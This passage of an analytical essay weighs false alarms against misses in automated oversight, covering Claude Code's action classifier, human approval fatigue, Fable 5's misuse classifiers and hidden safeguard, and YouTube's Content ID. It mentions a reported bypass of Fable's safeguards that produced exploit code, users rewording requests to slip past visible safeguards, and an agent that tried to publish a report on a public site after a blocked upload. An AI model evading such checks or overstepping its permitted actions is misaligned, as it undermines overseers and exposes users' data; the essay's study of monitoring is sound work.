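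The researchers then added one statement of the permitted scope to each request and submitted the same actions again. Across the three agents' approval systems, the miss rate for forbidden actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the false alarm rate for permitted actions fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Switching to a stronger model without adding the statement did not reliably help. When the agents themselves received the statement at the start, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts.

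These results probably overstate how much written permissions help. The benchmark leaves the requests vague on purpose, and the researchers took the added statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will forget things. Counting an approval as a miss is also a little harsh when the approver had no way of knowing the rule. Still, the experiment shows that missing information can cause both misses and false alarms at once. Making a monitor more cautious reduces misses but raises false alarms, while telling it what the user permits can reduce both.

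Clearer company rules seem to have the same effect. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave models 28 rules, with and without examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With the examples, one model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%. The data were synthetic and Beno works for the company Agent Approve, so an independent test on real work would be useful.

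### How many flags are correct?

Anthropic's article does not give a base rate for dangerous actions, so we don't know what share of the classifier's flags are correct. The three base rates below are assumptions. Each row shows what would happen if the classifier checked a million actions, wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones and missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

| Assumed base rate | Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
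|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

In the middle row, 999,000 actions are safe and the classifier blocks 0.4% of them, or 3,996. It also blocks 830 dangerous actions, so about 17% of its 4,826 flags are correct. At these error rates, half the flags would be correct if about 1 action in 210 were dangerous.

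Without the second stage, and with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the system would catch 934 dangerous actions, 104 more than with both stages. But it would also raise about 85,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct, and no team of people could review that many flags properly.

In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, the software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block. By the same arithmetic, a session with 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm at a false positive rate of 0.4%. If Gusto's sessions were around that length, they could have produced this figure without a single dangerous action. The figure therefore can't show whether the blocks were correct, although the article presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful. A Gusto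 engineer did find the blocks sensible, so many of them may have been correct.

### When half the alarms are false

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from several published monitors that score agents' behaviour for risk. Of these, 239 were false alarms, raised about safe behaviour. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across four combinations of monitor and test set.

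These figures are shares of alarms, so they are comparable to the last column of the table above, not to Anthropic's 0.4%. They depend heavily on the test set. One version of a monitor called AgentDoG was wrong in 45% of its alarms on one benchmark (122 of 269) but in only 9% on another (213 of 2,427). Across the larger benchmark, two monitors raised 4,054 alarms, of which 638 (16%) were false. Safety benchmarks usually contain far more dangerous behaviour than ordinary work does, so a monitor with the same error rates would be wrong in a larger share of its alarms in ordinary use. The monitors in this study were small models, however, and larger ones may do better.

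Yan and colleagues found no risk score below which a company could safely ignore its monitor's alarms to save time, because false and genuine alarms were mixed together at every level of the score. Of the 27 alarms with the lowest risk scores, 12 were false. Picking 27 at random would have given about 13 false alarms.

The researchers trained a separate program to rank the alarms, with those most likely to be false first. On average, about 23 of its top 27 were false and about four were genuine. The ranking would help a reviewer decide where to start, but dismissing those 27 alarms unread would be unsafe.

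Someone therefore has to investigate each alarm, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this uses up a limited supply of attention. It compares a monitor that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second monitor's routine referrals use up the attention that a dangerous one needs, although most people would assume that this monitor is safer. If a company sent every flag in the middle row of the table to a person who spent two minutes on each, the review would take about 160 hours and turn up 830 dangerous actions. The reviewer would reject five false alarms for every dangerous action found, and would probably not stay alert throughout.

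There is some evidence that people do become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on average in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

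Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. I don't find that decisive, because better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments.

 The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

Developers seem to take less care approving an agent's actions than reviewing its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The prompts may be partly to blame, since even a careful reading can tell a person very little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out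 that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### Would people do better?

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands. Users now accept 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March. This rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if only 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Testing whether users notice danger requires showing them a dangerous command and seeing what they do.

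Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt was different, so nothing harmful could run.

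The 1,053 testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it allowed. Both missed the other 110. A human check on everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, because they missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

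Anthropic designed the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so the company had an interest in the outcome. The testers' own work was not at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. The commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to ambiguous cases, where it is hard to tell whether the user consented.

The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected the safe commands in the study. A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. The classifier probably did not do anything close to that, since its false positive rate on employees' sessions was low, but those sessions involved different commands.

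Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Choices like that would make manual approval look worse than it is.

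The studies therefore support only the conclusion that the classifier probably stops more of the obvious dangers than a person who is clicking through prompts. They don't establish that it does better than an attentive expert, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

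### What a false alarm costs

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 safe actions would trigger about four false alarms. If a single false alarm ended the session, about 98% of sessions that long would fail. Anthropic avoids this with a design it calls deny-and-continue. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent usually finds one, so a false alarm typically causes one retry, and the user may never notice.

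Wu, Chen and colleagues' approval system works in a similar way, and in one test, a block led to a better result. A user asked an agent to update a database with a command that would also have deleted three tables. The system blocked the command and explained that running it would lose data. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

Retrying does not always work, because sometimes the blocked action is the only way to do what the user asked. In the reruns by Yang and colleagues, the agent Qwen Code often tried to write to a memory file, was blocked, and left the task unfinished. An agent's next attempt may also be worse than its first. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that too, which shows why it has to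 check retries as carefully as the original actions.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If false alarms were independent, the chance of blocking any three safe actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. They are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that retries a misclassified action will probably be blocked again for the same reason. Three blocks in a row may therefore mean that the agent is persistently doing something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misclassifying a legitimate request, and often only the user can tell which.

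At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach the limit of twenty after about 5,000 safe actions on average. A long enough job will therefore eventually need a person, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

This handover uses human attention better than a prompt for every command, because the user has seen few earlier requests and has a specific reason to look closely. However, Anthropic has not reported how well people decide at this point, and the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that rested reviewers do not necessarily decide well. Someone also has to be there to respond. One engineer described to Vorwerck an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If such an agent reached the limit at midnight, it would wait until morning for approval or, in a session with no user interface, shut down.

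## Why do operators block too much, and what limits it?

Claude Code's classifier would miss fewer dangerous actions if Anthropic dropped its second stage, but it would also raise about twenty times as many false alarms. Anthropic decided the extra safety wasn't worth that many false alarms. Other operators have accepted more false alarms in order to miss less, and some have blocked material they knew was probably harmless. That can be sensible if misses do enough damage, but it can also happen because needless blocks harm someone other than the operator.

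### When blocking pays

Suppose a monitor estimates that an item has probability *p* of being harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of a needless block and c_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking does damage only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Letting the item through has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

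If missing a harmful item is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any item that is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, the operator should block any item with more than a 1/1,001 chance of being harmful, or about 0.1%. Take 1,000 items that each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Blocking them all causes about 998 needless blocks and prevents about two harms, which together would have been as bad as 2,000 needless blocks.

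So a monitor can have low precision without being badly set. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Claude Code's classifier would raise almost five false alarms for each dangerous action it caught. Those false alarms are worth accepting if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible when the missed action deletes a database.

The rule also implies that making each block gentler can increase the number of blocks. Suppose the operator replaces refusals with a fallback to a weaker model, which prevents the harm equally well, but the user loses only a tenth as much. The threshold drops from 0.1% to about 0.01%, so the operator has reason to flag many more requests. Content ID may be an example, since rights holders who can take the advertising money and leave the video up have little reason to limit their claims. Claude Code similarly makes false alarms less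 disruptive by denying an action and letting the agent continue.

In practice, a classifier's score is often not a reliable probability, and nobody knows how much harm a disaster that has not happened would do. Raising the assumed harm of a miss from 100 to 10,000 times that of a needless block lowers the blocking threshold from about 1% to 0.01%. An operator can therefore justify almost any amount of blocking by imagining a bad enough disaster. The formula also assumes that a block prevents the harm, but a block achieves little if the user can get the same help from another model.

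### When someone else bears the cost

A self-interested operator will use its own costs in the formula, and these may differ greatly from everyone's combined costs. In an invented copyright example, removing a lawful video costs the uploader $99 and the platform $1 in lost advertising. Leaving an infringing video up costs the rights holder $100, which the platform must pay in damages if it ignores a valid notice.

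When everyone's losses are counted, a needless removal and a missed infringement each cost $100, so the platform should remove a video only if it is more likely than not to infringe. The platform itself loses only $1 from a needless removal but $100 from a miss, so its own losses are lowest if it removes any video with more than about a 1% chance of infringing. It would therefore save money, on average, by obeying a notice that was 95% likely to be wrong.

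American law increases the real imbalance. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. Section 512(g) of the DMCA, by contrast, generally protects a platform from an uploader's claims if it removes material in good faith and follows the statute's procedure for counter-notices, which uploaders use to contest removals.

These rules apply once a platform has received a notice. Before then, it may face no penalty for missing an infringement, so the same safe harbour gives it little reason to look. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, points out that safe harbours can even discourage monitoring, because a platform that looks may become aware of infringements and then be liable for leaving them up. Platforms under such a law may therefore enforce too much against reported copies while doing too little about the rest.

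Google spent more than $100 million on Content ID. Grosse Ruse-Khan suggests that platforms make such investments to avoid lawsuits and stay ahead of stricter laws, which leads them to err on the side of enforcement, but he gives more weight to advertising. YouTube appears to keep 40% to 50% of the money from videos that rights holders claim. If a wrongful claim only redirects the rest from the uploader to a record label, YouTube loses almost nothing. If the uploader was not running advertisements, YouTube may gain from the error.

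An AI developer's incentives are less one-sided. Customers who run into needless blocks can move to a competitor, so the developer bears part of the harm from those blocks. It also bears only part of the harm from a miss, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly be strangers. If it bears a tenth of both harms, its threshold for blocking does not change. If it bears half the harm from needless blocks but only a twentieth of the harm from misses, a threshold of 0.1% rises to about 1%, and the developer blocks too little. Self-interest could therefore lead a developer to block too much or too little, depending on whether it fears blame for a disaster more than losing customers.

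### YouTube's choice in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic. These reviewers enforced its Community Guidelines, which cover matters such as violence, child safety and spam, not copyright. Normally, software flags a suspect video and a reviewer makes the decision. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. Their job resembles that of the second stage in Anthropic's classifier.

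With fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some of them broke no rules. The alternative was to limit removals to what people had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

The figures below come from YouTube. Tubefilter (2020) reported the removals, MyJoyOnline (2020) reported the appeals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reported the reinstatements.

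| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals rose by about 87%, while successful appeals almost quadrupled. If the original number of appeals still succeeded at the old rate, about 75% of the additional appeals must have succeeded. We would expect this from a lower removal threshold, because the additional videos an operator removes are the ones it was least sure about, so their error rate is higher than average.

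The true number of wrongful removals is unknown. Reinstated videos amounted to only 1.4% of removals in the second quarter, but uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The 50% success rate of those appeals doesn't apply to the other 97%, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. MyJoyOnline reported that three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many uploaders may not have cared enough to complain. The low view counts also make it hard to tell how much harm YouTube prevented, because the software may have caught the videos before they spread, or hardly anyone might have watched them anyway.

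YouTube tried to limit the harm its mistakes did to uploaders. It gave no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident of a violation, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. By September, it was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, acknowledged that the machines could not be as precise as people. The decision to remove videos without human review may still have been right, but YouTube did not publish an estimate of the harmful videos it would otherwise have missed, so outsiders cannot check whether catching them justified the extra errors.

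### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

YouTube blocked too much because it had too few reviewers. Anthropic blocked too much in June 2026 because it wanted to release a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to the public before its misuse classifiers were precise. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to trusted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers).

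Flagged requests go to a weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8), and Anthropic's apps tell the user. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that it knew were probably benign. The company calls this zone a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a safeguard into letting something through. A user who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only material that is still very unlikely to be harmful.

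Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that these classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as users' requests and the model's output, so a user can trigger a block with text they did not write. As with a copyright filter, a mistaken block harms the person whose conduct the classifier is judging.

Users soon found absurd examples of overblocking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards. A bug report in *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a session flagged after the user had typed only a greeting.

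The evidence from medicine is more systematic. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, put harmless health questions to Fable 5 during its first deployment. Fallback depended on disease words and how a question was framed, not on unsafe intent. The words most closely associated with it included "survive" (95%) and "cancer" (90%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 questions that made Fable fall back. This doesn't show that Google's safeguards were better, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is far less capable and its answers carry less risk. But answering a question about surviving cancer seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

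The classifiers also affected some users far more than others, which the average of under 5% of sessions doesn't show. Someone using Fable to edit a novel might never have triggered them, while a biologist could hardly avoid doing so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the flagged questions and 56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. The gap also roughly measures how much a fallback helps a user, compared with no answer.

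thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the trade. The realistic alternative to a Fable that hands over 5% of the time was no Fable at all, which would have left users with Opus 100% of the time. Anthropic makes much the same argument, saying that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good reply to someone who never asks about biology. It does less for the biologist, who got little from the early release, though the biologist was not much worse off than before either.

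### How one bypass changed the balance

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

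Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the miss did almost no damage to the public but cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. The government may have judged the danger differently, and Anthropic had an interest in playing it down. Either way, Anthropic had learned that a miss could lose it a lot of money even if it did little harm to the public.

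Anthropic responded as the cost rule would predict. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### The August change

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional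 drug development.

The 85% is a fall in the number of fallbacks, so it does not give the false positive rate before or after. If the new classifier catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were needless. But Anthropic says only that the new one still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, and it gave no miss rate, so some of the reduction may come from harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

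If most of it did not, the cost rule explains only part of the original over-blocking. The rule sets the threshold for a given classifier, but a better classifier lets the operator block less without missing more. The serious harm a miss could cause justified caution in June, but it would not have justified keeping the crude classifier once Anthropic could build a better one.

Complaints and the risk of losing customers gave Anthropic a reason to do that work, but its billing policy weakens that reason. If a biology, distillation or AI-development classifier stops a request before Fable has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the blocked request, and the user pays separately for any answer from Opus. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have the fewest false positives. Attackers will make fewer attempts if they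 have to pay for each one. But honest users also pay when a classifier blocks them by mistake, so Anthropic bears less of the cost of those mistakes.

### The dispute over a hidden safeguard

Fable 5 had one safeguard that the launch announcement did not mention, which covered the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic worried about speeding up rival developers who might not take adequate precautions. When a classifier detected work on developing these models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing.

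The policy appeared in the system card, the long document in which Anthropic reports a model's tests and safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The main argument for secrecy was that it would allow fewer false alarms. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly. If users see a notice each time a request is flagged, they can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. This is harder with a hidden safeguard, because users who get a mediocre answer cannot easily tell whether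 the safeguard was responsible. A visible safeguard therefore has to block a wider range of requests, and the additional people it blocks are mostly innocent.

Critics replied that a tool should either do a task or openly refuse it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the secrecy "appalling", and reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened suspicions that safety was an excuse for monopoly. The suspicion had some basis, since the rule limited work that competed with Anthropic's own.

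*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the more practical objection that users cannot report mistaken flags they never see. Such reports had helped to improve earlier classifiers. The safeguard could also grow in scope without anyone outside noticing. Researchers working on AI safety could not tell whether their projects were affected, and some were reluctant to use Fable at all. The 0.03% estimate did not reassure them, because far more people had reason to wonder whether they were among the 0.03%.

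A comment on that essay shows how hard such a switch can be to detect. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a user checking the math in a machine-learning paper was moved to Opus. Opus's work was so good that the user would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days, apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Requests for help with frontier model development now fall back visibly, like those in the other categories. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, warned that the change would cause more false positives while Anthropic improved the classifiers, and told users how to report mistaken flags.

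The cost rule gives a reason to think Anthropic was right to change course, even with that drawback. A hidden safeguard may begin with fewer false positives, but the operator hears no complaints about them and loses no customers over any particular one, so it has little reason to keep the number low. An AI developer that hides its safeguards is in much the same position as a platform that can remove lawful videos with almost no consequences for itself.

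### How European law limits over-blocking

Complaints limited Anthropic's blocking because its customers could switch to another provider. Uploaders have fewer alternatives to YouTube, and European lawmakers have tried to limit blocking by law. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive imposes YouTube's licensing and filtering duties in Europe. It first pushes platforms to block more by increasing their liability for infringing uploads they miss.

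The same article also includes rules meant to protect lawful uploads. Under paragraph 7, cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not make lawful material unavailable. Users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Paragraph 9 requires a complaints procedure, with human review of any decision to block or remove an upload.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering provisions, arguing that they would lead platforms to block lawful speech in advance. In April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament and Council*, the court dismissed the case but interpreted the article in a way that limits filters. It accepted that large platforms must in practice use automated tools and that this restricts freedom of expression, but found the restriction justified because the article included sufficient safeguards.

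The court noted that, as worded, the law requires platforms to ensure that lawful uploads are protected, but only to make their best efforts to stop infringement. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block uploads in advance if the platform would have to make an independent legal assessment to know that they infringe. The court treated the complaints procedure as an addition to these protections, so a platform cannot block freely and rely on complaints to restore lawful uploads.

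But every filter makes some mistakes, and the court did not say how many are too many. A strict reading of paragraph 7 would rule out every filter, because all of them sometimes block a parody. A loose reading would leave mistakes to be fixed through complaints, an approach the court rejected. The ruling is clearest in extreme cases. A platform may block an exact copy of a whole film, and the law cannot require it to decide in advance whether a remix is a pastiche.

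Another gap is that paragraph 7 protects the availability of an upload but not the advertising income from it, which is what most Content ID claims take. Grosse Ruse-Khan argued in 2020 that debates about platform liability had concentrated on blocking and neglected claims on income. A rule against blocking may therefore give little help to a violinist when a record label claims the income from her own recording.

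### Germany's presumption

Germany turned the article into a more specific rule, which took effect in August 2021. Under this rule, some uploads are presumed lawful, and platforms must generally keep them up until they have decided any complaint. To qualify, an upload must combine less than half of another person's work with other material, although an image may appear whole. The extract must also be very short, or the uploader must declare that the law permits the use. Up to 15 seconds of film or sound counts as very short if the use makes no significant money.

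A filter can measure length but cannot determine whether something is a parody. The German law therefore has the filter apply the simple tests and provisionally accepts the uploader's declaration on everything else. A person then decides any complaint, normally within a week. Uploaders who repeatedly make false declarations temporarily lose the right to make them.

The law also shields the platform from liability for leaving a presumably lawful upload online while the complaint is pending. During that period, a miss costs the platform almost nothing, so it has no reason to block just in case. Rights holders bear the risk instead, but they get some compensation because platforms must pay authors for the short extracts.

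The presumption has exceptions for cases where a week's delay would do too much damage. A trusted rights holder can have an upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and the rights holder declares that the presumption is wrong and that continued availability would significantly harm the work's commercial value. Rights holders can also demand blocking during a film's first showing or a live sports broadcast, when most of the money is made within hours.

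### What would an equivalent for AI agents look like?

The German rule works because a platform can take a video down later. Many of an agent's actions can also be reversed. If an agent edits a file and the project keeps earlier versions, a monitor could let the edit through, record it and leave any dispute for later. Claude Code already exempts edits inside the user's project from its classifier, partly for this reason. A wider presumption might cover files the agent created during the session, or deletions from a folder with a recent backup.

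As with the German extract limit, software can check these conditions without judging anyone's purpose. For other actions, the equivalent of an uploader's declaration would be a user's statement of what the agent may do. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one such statement reduced both misses and false alarms. The statement would have to come from the user, because an agent's own assurance that it has permission is weak evidence.

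For an action that nobody can undo, the default should be reversed, and the system should block the action until the user decides. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, waiting an hour for an answer usually does far less harm than a mistaken deletion. There will be exceptions, such as when an agent is trying to contain a cyberattack in progress and a delay would let the attack do more damage.

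A presumption of this kind would not work for the requests that most worry Anthropic. Once a model has explained how to make a virus more dangerous, a reviewer cannot take the explanation back. For these requests, checking in advance who users are and what they work on protects legitimate users better. Anthropic is developing such access for biologists. It helps people with a recognised employer more than students or independent researchers, so everyone else still depends on how wide the safety margin is.

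The European court's idea of a required result would be harder to copy. A law could forbid monitors from obstructing legitimate work, but it would first have to define legitimate work, whereas copyright law could draw on centuries of practice with quotation and parody. It would be simpler to make the operator pay more of the cost of its false alarms. If Anthropic refunded users whenever it agreed that a block was mistaken, it would lose money on those blocks but could still charge attackers for their attempts.

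## Do appeals correct wrongful flags?

In the Polish case, the EU's Court of Justice said that a platform cannot block content freely and rely on complaints to correct mistakes. Content ID still relies on complaints. Arnórsson and colleagues explain that YouTube does not verify the ownership data that rights holders enter, so disputes by uploaders are the main way of correcting it. A YouTube team also looks for faulty reference files, and when it removes one, every claim based on that file is removed too. Other mistaken claims generally stand unless the uploader objects.

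### How a Content ID dispute works

Suppose a record label makes a copyright claim on a violinist's video of her own performance. She can dispute the claim if she has the rights, if an exception such as fair use applies, or if the software misidentified the music. The label then has 30 days to respond. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, it can release the claim, reinstate it or request the video's removal. If it does nothing, the claim expires.

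If the label reinstates the claim, she may be able to appeal, and the label has seven days to respond. It cannot simply reinstate the claim again, but it can send a formal removal request, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives her channel a copyright strike, and a channel with enough strikes can lose its account. The label may also schedule the removal for a week later, which gives her time to avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal and leaving the claim on the video.

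Her last resort is a counter-notice, which must include her address so that the label can sue her. The label then has ten business days to show that it has started legal action, and if it doesn't, YouTube restores the video. If she replies at once and the label always waits until the last day, the whole process takes about seven weeks. When a claim blocks a video, some uploaders can skip the dispute and go straight to the seven-day appeal.

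If both sides want the video to carry ads, YouTube holds the advertising money during the dispute and pays it to whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds the revenue from the first day of the claim. If the uploader disputes it later, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the day of the dispute. So if the violinist notices the claim after two weeks and wins, the label still gets the first two weeks' income. For a video that gets most of its views soon after release, that could be most of the money.

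The label that made the claim decides both the dispute and the appeal, even though it may be earning money from the claim. YouTube's reason is that it cannot tell who owns a work, what somebody has licensed or whether a use is fair. That is a good reason when the dispute is about a private licence, which YouTube cannot see, but a weaker one when the composer died in 1750. YouTube could run a cheap automated check of the composition's copyright status, as Arnórsson and colleagues did, before asking the label to judge its own claim.

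### What happened to 2.5 billion claims

Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the Content ID claims that rights holders made in 2025 (12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368), according to TorrentFreak's summary of YouTube's figures. They won 67.42% of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, at this first stage. Uploaders who went on to appeal won 75% of the time.

Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the rights holder must sue to keep the video down. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so at most about a hundred of the 2.5 billion claims went before a judge with no stake in the result.

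An earlier edition of the transparency report by YouTube, covering July to December 2023, breaks the process down further.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputed | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Disputes won by the uploader | 2,775,188 | 66% of disputes |
| Disputes lost, then appealed | 84,665 | 6% of lost disputes |
| Appeals made directly, without a dispute | 94,343 | 0.01% of claims |
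| Appeals won by the uploader | 97,175 | 54% of all appeals |
| Appeals lost because the uploader withdrew or deleted the video | 68,347 | 84% of lost appeals |
| Appeals lost because YouTube removed the video | 13,486 | 16% of lost appeals |
| Counter-notices after those removals | 2,996 | 22% of removals |

Uploaders did not appeal about 94% of the disputes they lost, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Some had probably realised they were in the wrong. Others may have been put off by the risk of a strike, which becomes more serious on appeal. The same two explanations fit the 68,347 appeals that ended when the uploader withdrew or deleted the video.

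The 0.35% for 2025 is not Content ID's error rate. It may include correct claims, because an uploader wins automatically if the rights holder doesn't answer. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study by Berkowitz of 29 disputed claims, in which rights holders released eight and let the other 21 expire. The uploader won all 29, but there is no sign that anyone examined the claims that expired. A label with a sound claim might still ignore a dispute over a video that earns a few cents. A dispute that the uploader loses doesn't prove that the claim was right either, since the claimant decided it.

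The much bigger problem is the 2.49 billion claims that nobody disputed. If only 1% of them were wrong, that would be about 25 million errors, almost three times as many as were overturned in disputes. YouTube counts a claim as undisputed even if the uploader cleared it by cutting out or replacing the music, so a violinist who deletes her own performance to escape a mistaken claim is counted as not objecting.

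### Why do so few uploaders object?

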